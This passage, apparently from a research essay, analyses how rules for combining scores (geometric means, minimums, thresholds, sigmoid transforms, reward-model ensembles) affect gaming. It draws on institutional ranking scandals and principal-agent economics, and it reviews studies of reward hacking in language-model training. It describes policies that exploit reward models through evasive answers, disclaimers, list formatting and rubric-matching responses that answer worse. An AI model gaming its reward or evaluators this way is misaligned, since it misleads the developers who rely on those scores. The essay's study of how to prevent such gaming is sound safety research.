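The geometric mean makes the false class sizes more than 25% more valuable, because class size is the weak indicator. The minimum makes them more than twelve times as valuable, but removes any reason to exaggerate the strong indicator.

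A concave rule does better at limiting the gain from a false score when that score ends up far above the others. Suppose a law school has an honest score of 50 for graduate outcomes, weighted at 15%, and 60 for everything else. Reporting 93 for outcomes would raise its total by about 6.5 points under a weighted sum and 5.7 under a geometric mean, so the geometric mean would only modestly deter a lie this large.

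As in the two-signal model, the effort needed to raise each score matters. Reducing class sizes requires hiring teachers, but misreporting them only requires entering a different number, which is about equally easy for every unaudited indicator. A concave rule therefore mainly affects which number a dishonest institution changes.

The English evidence is consistent with this. Inspectors found rewritten times for the 8-minute target, which was the hardest one for ambulance services to meet. But that was also the target they checked, so the finding is weaker support than it seems.

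Index builders can also cap a specific form of gaming. Times Higher Education's *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) announces a cap on self-citations in the 2028 edition of its World University Rankings, to protect them from manipulation. Like a saturating transformation, a cap stops further inflation from raising the score past a certain point. But builders have to know which form of gaming to cap, and a limit on self-citations would not affect researchers who agreed to cite one another instead.

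A concave rule discourages lobbying over the formula less than it discourages other kinds of gaming. The attempt to count Hong Kong's data towards China's score would have made sense under any rule that rewarded higher scores. Under a geometric mean, lobbyists have an extra reason to ask for a change to the floor of a scale, because this can change a total dramatically, as it did for Zimbabwe in the Human Development Index.

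Outside pressure on a formula can be legitimate. Critics objected that U.S. News favored wealthy universities by rewarding selective admissions. U.S. News eventually dropped that indicator and gave more weight to graduation rates. Thaddeus expects universities to respond by graduating students whose work doesn't merit it and by turning down brilliant but erratic applicants.

### Thresholds and the worst indicator

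The star ratings used thresholds, which concave rules need not have. A threshold gives no credit for progress that stays below the line or for further progress above it. This draws effort to cases just short of the line, where a small change, real or fake, is enough to earn the credit.

Ambulance services faced thresholds at two levels. For a single call, a response in 8 minutes and 10 seconds counted the same as one in 12 minutes, because both missed the 8-minute limit. Staff complained that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. For a whole service, the thresholds were 65% and 75% of life-threatening calls answered in time. Suppose a service answered 740 of 1,000 such calls in time. Taking 11 seconds off the recorded time for each of ten calls that had just missed the limit would bring it to 75% and remove two penalty points. If the ratings had used the average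 response time instead, the same changes would have improved it by about a tenth of a second.

That protection comes from smoothness rather than diminishing returns. A plain average of response times has no diminishing returns, yet it would also have made the ten alterations almost worthless.

Services above a threshold have little reason to improve further. Bevan and Hood found that ambulance services aimed to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it, and some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within 8 minutes. Raising the target each year gives managers a reason to hold back if they expect this year's result to become next year's target. Soviet planners set factory targets this way, and factory directors learned to exceed the plan, but never by much.

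A weighted sum can also contain thresholds. U.S. News grouped classes into size bands, with the first boundary at 20 students, and Columbia's review found that the university had overreported classes below that boundary and underreported those with 20 to 29. In fall 2021, 17% of Columbia's undergraduate classes had 20 to 24 students, so many were within a few students of counting as small. Thaddeus gives the extreme example of a university with 90 classes of 5 students and 10 classes of 500. It could truthfully report that 90% of its classes were small, although more than 90% of enrollments would be in the classes of 500.

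In reward design, a software test or a length limit creates the same kind of cutoff. Smoothing the signal would help even if the developer then simply added the signals together.

If a smooth minimum replaced thresholds, an institution's ranking would still depend heavily on its lowest score. This would make auditing easier, because the auditor would know which score the institution has most reason to fake. Under a weighted sum, it could have reason to fake any indicator with substantial weight. But the lowest reported score may not be the one to check, since a successful fake would already have raised the faked score above others. An auditor would do better to check scores that recently stopped being the lowest or that are just above a threshold.

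Bevan and Hood recommend closing gaps in auditing and adding some randomness to monitoring, so that managers know the general standards but not exactly how and when officials will check them. U.S. News kept the weights of its class-size bands secret, possibly to discourage gaming, but Columbia still reported wrong figures. Secrecy would probably be even less effective against a policy in training, which can move towards a heavily weighted signal without knowing the formula.

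## What the signals leave out

An English hospital cancelled follow-up eye appointments, which did not count toward its rating. Economists studied this problem, in which people neglect work that doesn't affect their pay, long before anyone trained a language model on rewards.

### When one task goes unmeasured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect things like curiosity and creative thinking.

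A simple case of their model shows when the critics are right. A teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into creative thinking. The school pays a fixed salary plus $a$ for each unit of $t_1$, and pays nothing for $t_2$ because it cannot measure it. The teacher enjoys some teaching for its own sake, so the personal cost of the effort is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + c\,t_1 t_2 - m(t_1 + t_2),$$

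where $m$ is the enjoyment and $c$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the tasks compete. Maximizing pay minus cost gives

$$t_1 = \frac{a + m(1-c)}{1-c^2}, \qquad t_2 = m - c\,t_1.$$

Higher pay raises $t_1$, and each extra unit of $t_1$ takes away $c$ units of $t_2$. If the two kinds of effort are worth $B_1$ and $B_2$ per unit to the school, the best rate of pay is

$$a = B_1 - cB_2.$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $B_1$ is 1. The school should pay 0.5 if creative thinking is worth as much as basic skills, and nothing if creative thinking is worth twice as much, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the tasks help each other instead, $c$ is negative and the school should pay more than $B_1$.

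Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a builder who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can check, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure. If the builder finds both kinds of attention equally taxing, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to neglect the unmeasured qualities entirely. If the job is worthless without those qualities, a fixed wage with no bonus is best.

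In training, the incentive depends on how large the reward is relative to the KL penalty. The starting model's habits correspond to the teacher's enjoyment, because they can preserve qualities that nobody rewards. A concave reward weakens the incentive as a score rises, so those qualities are more likely to survive than under a linear reward with the same initial slope. But the teacher's choice of where to stop depends only on the slope at that point, so a lower flat rate could lead to the same choice. A developer could likewise get the same protection by reducing the weight on a linear reward or strengthening the KL penalty.

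### Optimizing an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens without such a brake. They call the objective that a designer gives an AI system a proxy, and they assume the following:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- Every attribute uses up limited resources.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
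- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each of those it includes.
- The system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more resources to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Here is one possible outcome if no attribute can fall below zero.

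| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Replacing the sum of revenue and engagement with their geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum leads to the same final state, in which the two included attributes are perfectly balanced and the omitted ones still fall to zero. The saturating transformation $x/(1+x)$ also leads to this state, because it keeps increasing with $x$.

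Targets work a little better. If the designer penalizes the squared distance of revenue and engagement from 5, the system gains nothing by pushing either one past 5 at the expense of diversity and well-being, but it still has no incentive to preserve them.

Neth's 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes two faults in proxies. A *subset proxy* leaves out some of the features that matter. Other proxies include every feature but combine them with the wrong function, such as $x + y$ when the true value is a weighted sum $\alpha x + \beta y$. Changing the aggregation rule can correct the function, but it cannot supply a missing feature.

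The loss in the table is modest because the floors are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a further condition, true utility can fall below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, the condition is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or very bad. For example, let true utility be $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, with $x + y$ at most 10 and $y$ omitted. At (5, 5), utility is about −0.01. If $y$ can fall to −5, maximizing $x$ lowers utility to about −148, or to about −22,000 if $y$ can fall to −10.

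The diminishing returns in this utility function help produce the collapse, because each extra unit of $x$ adds less utility than the one before, while each lost unit of $y$ removes more. If human values have diminishing returns, as Armstrong argues, omitting something from the reward becomes more dangerous.

Neth objects that the condition doesn't establish whether real floors are low, and that it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler test, which is whether some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. If so, fully optimizing the proxy must eventually do harm. The recommendation system meets this test because true utility without any diversity is at most 17.3, below the starting value of 18. But Neth's result doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

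*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence from a language model trained on medical rubrics with a strong judge. When a panel of frontier models compared answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The paper attributes the reversal to rubrics that leave out important failings, and suggests that a model can meet the listed criteria while becoming less precise, relevant or concise. Judgements without a rubric are also imperfect, but errors in applying the listed criteria would not easily explain such a large reversal.

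### Hiding the weights

Bevan and Hood recommended some unpredictability in how officials assess hospitals. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when such unpredictability makes people balance their effort. In their model, each of two types of agent finds a different one of two tasks easier, and the employer does not know which type an agent is. If both tasks earn the same known rate, the agent does only the easier one. Offering a choice of linear pay schemes cannot get both types to work on both tasks.

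Suppose instead that the employer draws lots to decide which task to pay for, after the agent has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk will then put some effort into each. If the paid task earns $\beta$ per unit and the harder task costs $h$ times as much effort, the gap between the two efforts is

$$\frac{\ln h}{r\beta},$$

where $r$ measures the agent's dislike of risk. With $h = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, an agent with $r = 4$ does about a quarter more of the easier task. At $r = 1$, the agent does two and a half times as much of it, and below about 0.4 the agent ignores the harder task.

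The employer has to compensate the agent for bearing this risk. Ederer and colleagues find that randomization can beat any linear scheme the agent knows in advance only if the employer does not know which task the agent finds easier, the agent dislikes risk enough, and the employer places enough value on balanced effort across tasks. They add that a nonlinear rule the agent knows in advance could create the same incentives at lower cost, but they set such rules aside as too complicated. This counts in favor of concave aggregation, because a developer can easily program a nonlinear rule and a policy does not have to understand it.

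Random weights are less promising for a policy, because training normally maximizes average reward, which doesn't penalize risk. If the reward is $x_1$ half the time and $x_2$ the other half, its average is the average of the two signals. Yang and colleagues randomly leave out rubric criteria during training. Any benefit from this must come from a different mechanism than the one in this model. For example, a trick that depends on one criterion could be rewarded less consistently.

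Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014), in an earlier version of the paper, also consider rewarding the weaker performance more. The employer sees both results, then pays the smaller of two wages:

$$\min\{\alpha + \beta x_1 + k\beta x_2,\; \alpha + \beta x_2 + k\beta x_1\}.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the measured results, $\alpha$ is a fixed payment, and $k$ is below 1, so the weaker result always has the larger weight. With $k = 0$, the variable part of the wage is $\beta$ times the minimum. When both schemes get the agent to work on both tasks, this scheme produces more even effort than drawing lots and exposes the agent to less risk. The agent has an extra reason to balance effort, because neglecting a task makes that task more likely to have the larger weight.

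A known scheme with equal weights is still better if the agent finds both tasks equally hard and their measurement errors are not perfectly correlated. It is also better if the agent would neglect one task anyway, or if the employer cares too little about balance. Drawing lots and paying the smaller wage both encourage the agent to work on both tasks, because either task might affect the agent's pay, but they give no reason to do a task that the employer never measures.

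### Adding more signals

In the recommendation example, the system can trade any attribute for any other, limited only by resources, but real attributes are often correlated. An answer that cites the right studies, reports their results correctly and explains its reasoning is probably useful, even if no signal measures usefulness. It may be easy to produce a useless answer that scores well on one of these qualities, but producing one that scores well on all of them takes more skill. Adding signals can therefore protect qualities that no signal measures.

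Suppose a policy has $m$ independent ways to make small changes to its responses, and each change affects every quality in proportion to its size. Holding $J$ independent signals steady leaves $m - J$ independent ways to vary the responses. With five ways and three signals, the policy has two left and may be able to use them to lower an omitted quality without changing any score. With five signals it has none left, so the scores determine the omitted quality.

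A more capable policy might have fifty ways to vary its responses, and the same five signals would leave forty-five of them unconstrained. The protection against gaming therefore weakens as models improve, unless the signals improve too. Even when the scores determine an omitted quality, raising them could lower it, so the protection works only if that quality rises with the scores.

A concave rule can indirectly protect a quality that no signal measures if that quality is correlated with the ones that are measured. For example, if usefulness rises with both accuracy and clarity, a policy that sacrifices clarity for accuracy may become less useful, and a concave rule discourages that sacrifice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines a related possibility by grouping rubric criteria into dimensions in which every criterion must hold, then testing the policy on criteria it never trained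 against. But the concave rule's benefit depends on correlations that a stronger optimizer can break.

Better models might also write fuller rubrics and judge answers more accurately, so coverage could improve as policies become more capable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI, argues that coverage will instead fall towards zero as AI agents use more tools. On its account, the number of qualities that matter grows with the number of possible tool combinations, while developers can add checks only in proportion to the number of tools.

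For instance, suppose each tool and each pair of tools introduces one quality that matters, and developers add one check per tool. Ten tools introduce 55 qualities, and the checks cover 18% of them. A hundred tools introduce 5,050, and the checks cover 2%. The argument is weaker if one check can cover many combinations, as a test of the finished work might.

### Changing the signals during training

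Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, which they also combine. One is to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels, so that gains on the proxy are real gains. This is difficult when nobody can list everything the system should leave unchanged.

The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. In the worst case, the system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on an included one, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the system does not waste resources in this way, people can keep true utility rising by including in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource and updating that selection often enough.

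Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state in their model. At each step, the proxy includes only the attribute with the most to gain from extra resources and the one with the least, while the others stay fixed. In the table's starting state, these are revenue, at 1, and well-being, at 7. Maximizing their sum while holding engagement and diversity at 5 moves both to 5, which gives the highest possible true utility.

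But this step requires a measure of community well-being, and the designers left well-being out because it was so hard to measure. Neth raises the same objection more generally, arguing that people who could measure every feature and its importance would have little need for a proxy.

*MetaRubric* (2026) updates the proxy in rubric training. It uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of criteria, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. This could close gaps as a policy begins to exploit them, if the revision process recognizes the answers that exploit them as errors.

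Neth's least demanding suggestion is to stop optimizing when things seem to be getting worse overall, then look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether true quality is rising or falling. In the medical experiment, comparisons without a rubric could have given such a warning if developers had run them during training and kept the results out of the reward.

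## Diminishing returns applied to reward models

Several research teams have trained language models on rewards with diminishing returns, usually to make the models both helpful and harmless. Most report that the models improved, but it is harder to tell how much the diminishing returns contributed, because most of the transformations also shrank the reward or made low scores count for more.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

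*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to some reference response to the same prompt. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, the probability that a response is good is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are the reward model's scores for the response and the reference.

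The goal is for the trained policy to produce each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times the probability that it is good. Training with a KL penalty weights each response's starting probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$, so it achieves this goal at $\lambda = 1$ if the reward is the log probability that the response is good.

When there are several reward models, Wang and colleagues want responses that are good in every respect. They assume that, for a given prompt and response, people judge each quality independently. The probability of being good in every respect is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

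$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_{i,\text{ref}}).$$

A developer therefore only has to transform each score and add the results. Subtracting the reference also removes the effect of the arbitrary zero point, because any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out.

Far below the reference, the transformed score rises almost one for one with the original. At the reference it rises half as fast as the original, and three points above the reference it rises about a twentieth as fast. The transformed score is −0.69 at the reference and can never exceed 0, so a response that has reached the reference can gain at most 0.69 more from that signal.

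Suppose a response is at its reference on two signals, λ is 1, and a trick adds 10 to one score. The trick makes the response about 22,000 times more likely relative to other responses with raw scores, but only about twice as likely with transformed scores. Under the transform, even a trick that inflated both scores without limit would make the response at most four times as likely.

The transformation also limits how much loss on the other signal an inflated score can offset. With raw scores, the response could lose 10 points on the other signal without lowering its overall score, but with transformed scores it could lose only 1.1. Inflating the first score further would not raise that limit.

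Diminishing returns protect much less against gaming when scores are below the reference. A trick that lifts a score from five points below the reference to the reference makes the response 75 times more likely, compared with 148 times for raw scores. A high reference therefore leaves more room for gaming to increase the reward.

In an example from Wang and colleagues that doesn't involve gaming, people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Most people would hardly notice the difference, but training on raw scores favors the second response by a factor of 10. Training on transformed scores reduces that factor to 1.01.

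### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on comparisons of chatbot responses published by the AI company Anthropic, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of the data to train two small reward models, then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 against them. To check for gaming, they scored the results with a much larger reward model that had not been used in that training. In the tests with a single reward, they also used another version of PaLM 2 to pick the better response.

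For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the prompt. With one reward at a time, the transformed score beat the raw score at every KL divergence, according to both judges.

They also measured two tricks directly. Policies trained on raw scores learned to format helpful answers as lists and to answer sensitive questions by recommending a professional, such as a therapist or lawyer. Both were much less common among policies trained on transformed scores. This is better evidence about gaming than a win rate, which could rise for other reasons.

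The log-sigmoid curve did not work without a suitable reference. When Wang and colleagues set the reference to zero for every prompt, the policy did worse than with raw scores. Subtracting a suitable reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

They then combined the two rewards and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. They counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better under both best-of-n, with n up to 191, and reinforcement learning. At low KL divergence, where there was little gaming to prevent, they attribute the advantage to better balance between the two qualities. At high divergence, the weighted sum's success rate fell and the gap grew much wider.

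The large reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the small ones, so it could have missed responses that exploit flaws in that data. But the test holds the amount of optimization roughly equal, which many tests of new rewards do not. To reach the same divergence, Wang and colleagues had to use a smaller λ with the transformed reward. This weakens the ceiling, because a response can gain at most a factor of $2^{1/\lambda}$ above one reference, which is about 1,000 at λ = 0.1.

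### The order of responses stays the same

Applying a strictly increasing function to a single reward cannot change which response best-of-n selects, because the responses stay in the same order. A hard cap can change the selection, but only by creating ties among the responses that score above it. The best-of-n gains that Wang and colleagues found must therefore have come from how the transformation combines two signals.

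Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the gaps between scores, so transforming a single reward can affect the outcome, but the top-scoring response still scores highest. Suppose half of the starting model's responses are mediocre and score 0, one in 10,000 is worthless but scores 10, and the rest are good and score 2. The table shows how often the policy would give the worthless response if training ran to completion, with a reference score of 0.

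| λ | Raw score | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 0.07% |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 98% |

With the transformation, the KL penalty can be much weaker before gaming takes over. Gaming still takes over once the penalty is weak enough, because the worthless response has a slightly higher reward than the good one.

### The Inada transformation

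Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe goods such as bread, which is enormously valuable to someone who has none and adds less and less value as the person gets more. In the version that they settled on, the transformation is

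$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1 + r - \tau) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau, \end{cases}$$

where τ is the threshold for a satisfactory score and β sets the penalty for falling short. They chose τ = 0 and β = 2, so a point lost below the threshold costs twice as much as it would with raw scores. A further parameter, γ, sets the curvature above the threshold, from a straight line at γ = 0 to the logarithm at γ = 1.

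This reward has no upper limit. With λ = 1, a trick that adds 10 to a score at the threshold makes the response 11 times more likely, and one that adds 1,000 makes it 1,001 times more likely.

Researchers had earlier tried the same logarithm on simple agents that learn to move around small grids. They used $1 - e^{-x}$ for negative scores and summed the results. The sum acts as a soft minimum, since a small gain on a signal at −3 is worth about 80 times as much as the same gain at 3. In a task where an agent had to deliver bottles without breaking them, agents learned faster with this rule than with one based on a safety threshold, but multiplying the safety signal by 100 hurt their performance. The researchers hoped that balancing objectives this way might also limit gaming, but they left that question for later work.

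Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the same Anthropic data that Wang and colleagues used. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to the raw helpfulness reward. A language model then compared the resulting policy's responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in a workshop version with the same title, identify this judge as Gemma 2 27B. Excluding ties, the judge chose the policy trained with the transformed reward 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

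They also tested each half of the transformation separately.

| Transformation of the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above the threshold, double slope below | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Logarithm above only | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Double slope below only | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With only the logarithm, the policy evaded questions so often that it almost never won on helpfulness. The argument for diminishing returns predicts the opposite, because extra harmlessness earned less reward while helpfulness earned as much as before. The double slope, which is also concave but has a single bend at the threshold, did better on its own.

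Another result in the paper casts doubt on all of these figures. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tried transforming helpfulness instead, in one case with γ = 0, β = 1 and τ = −3. These values reduce the formula to $r + 3$, which adds a constant to every score and so cannot change which policy is best. Yet this policy had win rates of 0.75 and 0.52 against the plain sum, the same as the main result. Adding 5 instead of 3 gave 0.47 and 0.57.

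Training runs may vary a lot by chance, or the constant may have disturbed the training algorithm. Either way, a win rate of 0.75 in this setup is weak evidence that the curve helped.

The experiment didn't measure gaming directly either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give examples in which the policy trained on the plain sum dodges questions, adds disclaimers, or ends with phrases such as "I hope that helps!"

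### Bounded rewards

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, without taking its logarithm. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. It runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at the reference, which is roughly where the policy starts. It has diminishing returns only for responses that score above the reference. Below the reference the curve is convex, so a very poor response gains little from a small improvement.

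They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had a language model compare its responses with the starting model's. These are the win rates after one pass through the training data, adjusted for response length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
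| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw score, rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The sigmoid prevented a complete collapse, but so did linear rescaling, which has no diminishing returns. Rescaling divides each score by the range of scores so far. Dividing the reward by a number has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying λ by that number. When Fu and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate test, the reward-model score fell and the win rate rose. Much of the sigmoid's benefit may therefore have come from making the reward smaller rather than from diminishing returns.

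Clipping failed despite having a ceiling. One likely reason is that the ceiling depended on the running mean, so it could rise with the policy's scores.

The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The two setups differ in many ways, including the KL penalty, which matters for any ceiling and was very weak here (λ = 0.005). The next table shows how many times more likely a response that starts at its reference or threshold would become if it gained 10 points from a trick and training ran to completion.

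| Reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | More than 10⁸⁶⁸ |
| Inada | 11 | 160,000 | About 10²⁰⁸ |
| Log-sigmoid | 2 | 32 | About 10⁶⁰ |
| Sigmoid | 1.6 | 12 | About 10⁴³ |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a λ of 0.2. At 0.005, none of these rewards could limit gaming indefinitely, so the sigmoid must have helped by changing how training proceeded. Fu and colleagues offer such an explanation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and extreme rewards make its predictions unstable, which leads to overly large policy updates. The sigmoid made less difference in GRPO, which has no critic. Another reason could be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can restore small gaps that the sigmoid has compressed.

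In further tests with PPO, Fu and colleagues compared the raw score with the sigmoid on four starting models. With raw scores, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also collapsed. Both remained stable with the sigmoid. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily under either reward. To check the automated judge, two of the authors compared 200 pairs of responses from the smaller Gemma model. One preferred the sigmoid-trained policy's responses 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

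Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has only a limited effect on the quality of the best policy reached during training. It mainly keeps the policy near its peak for longer. A developer who trained on raw scores and stopped at the right moment might do almost as well, but the sigmoid makes the timing less critical.

### One response or the average of many

A developer can apply a curve, such as a sigmoid, to each response's score and then average the results, or average the scores first and then apply the curve. Only the first method stops a rare, extreme score from producing a large reward. Suppose a policy's responses all score 0 until it learns a trick that scores 10,000 and uses it in one response in a thousand. Averaging the sigmoids of the individual scores gives 0.5 before the trick and 0.5005 after it. Taking the sigmoid of the average score gives 0.5 before and 0.99995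 after, because the trick raises the average to 10.

The minimum has the same ambiguity. A policy that alternates between responses scoring (9, 1) and (1, 9) gets 1 if the developer takes the minimum for each response, but 5 if the developer takes the minimum of the two average scores.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum of the averages. Its method steers a model while it writes, without retraining it. At each step, the model drafts 16 possible continuations, each 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and separate networks predict each draft's final score on each signal. The method then finds the weights on the signals that make the best achievable result as low as possible, which puts the weight on whichever signals have the lowest expected scores. It keeps the draft with the highest score under those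 weights and repeats the process.

They tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o as the judge. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the original model's response. The method won on 59.1% of 1,024 prompts, and the same procedure with equal weights won on 57.6%. The sampling error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

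Son and colleagues also tried taking the minimum for each response. They used best-of-n on complete responses, selecting by the lower of the two reward-model scores, by their average, or by one score alone.

| Selected by | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Average score | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
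| Helpfulness only | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

The minimum did worse than the average at every n, even though the judge scored responses by whichever quality was weaker. Its win rate also fell between n = 8 and n = 16, while the average's win rate kept rising. Son and colleagues attribute the fall to overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model, which also did badly when used alone.

When the lowest score is also easy to game, taking the minimum puts more optimization pressure on it than averaging would. The two reward models' arbitrary zero points also partly determined which score counted as lower.

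### Heavy-tailed errors

Squashing the reward could help most if a reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty does not reliably protect against heavy-tailed errors. Some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while their true quality is no better than the starting policy's.

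These policies give responses with extremely high scores, but very rarely. Suppose the probability that the starting model scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy that scores above a million once in every 100,000 responses raises the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

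Bounding the reward for each response removes this opportunity. If no response can score more than 1, one response in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average. Kwa and colleagues agree that this would prevent the problem, but they warn that squashing the policy's average reward would not. Once that average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the squashed reward, so the policy does better by reducing its KL divergence from the starting model. Rare responses with extreme scores let it keep a high average while staying almost identical to that model, so quality hardly improves.

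A bounded reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, but a bounded reward would give the agent little incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous. The log-sigmoid partly avoids this because it is bounded above but not below, so it still penalizes larger losses more.

It is unclear how often reward models make errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, not heavy-tailed. They also searched for text that the reward model would score unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring text from this search in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search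 every possible text, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

If the errors are not heavy-tailed, something else must explain why quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the size of the error depends on the response's quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses accurately but makes errors on those within one standard deviation of the average, and these errors vary twice as much as quality does. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with large errors, so average quality moves back toward its starting level as selection gets stronger. Squashing the score would not help, because it would not change the order of the responses.

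## Reward-model ensembles and conservative aggregation

Squashing one reward model's scores doesn't change how it ranks responses, so any mistakes in the ranking remain. Adding a second reward model can change the ranking, because it may make different mistakes. An ensemble is a set of reward models that all measure the same thing. Developers have to combine the models' scores into one reward, as they do with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which measure different things.

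If a response scores 9 for correctness and 1 for safety, both scores may be right, and the developer has to decide how far correctness can make up for the danger. But when two reward models on the same scale score its correctness at 9 and 1, at least one of them is wrong, so the developer has to decide which score to believe rather than how to trade them off.

Because the members of an ensemble all estimate the same goal, a real improvement should raise every member's score, while a trick that exploits one member's mistake should raise only that member's. A rule that gives little credit for a single high score can therefore separate some gaming from real improvement. When each signal measures a different goal, no rule can do this from the scores alone.

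### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for K reward models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and mean $\bar r$:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance rule: } \bar r - c\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2,$$

where $c$ sets the penalty for disagreement. If one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the mean overrates it by 2. The minimum overrates a response only if every member does.

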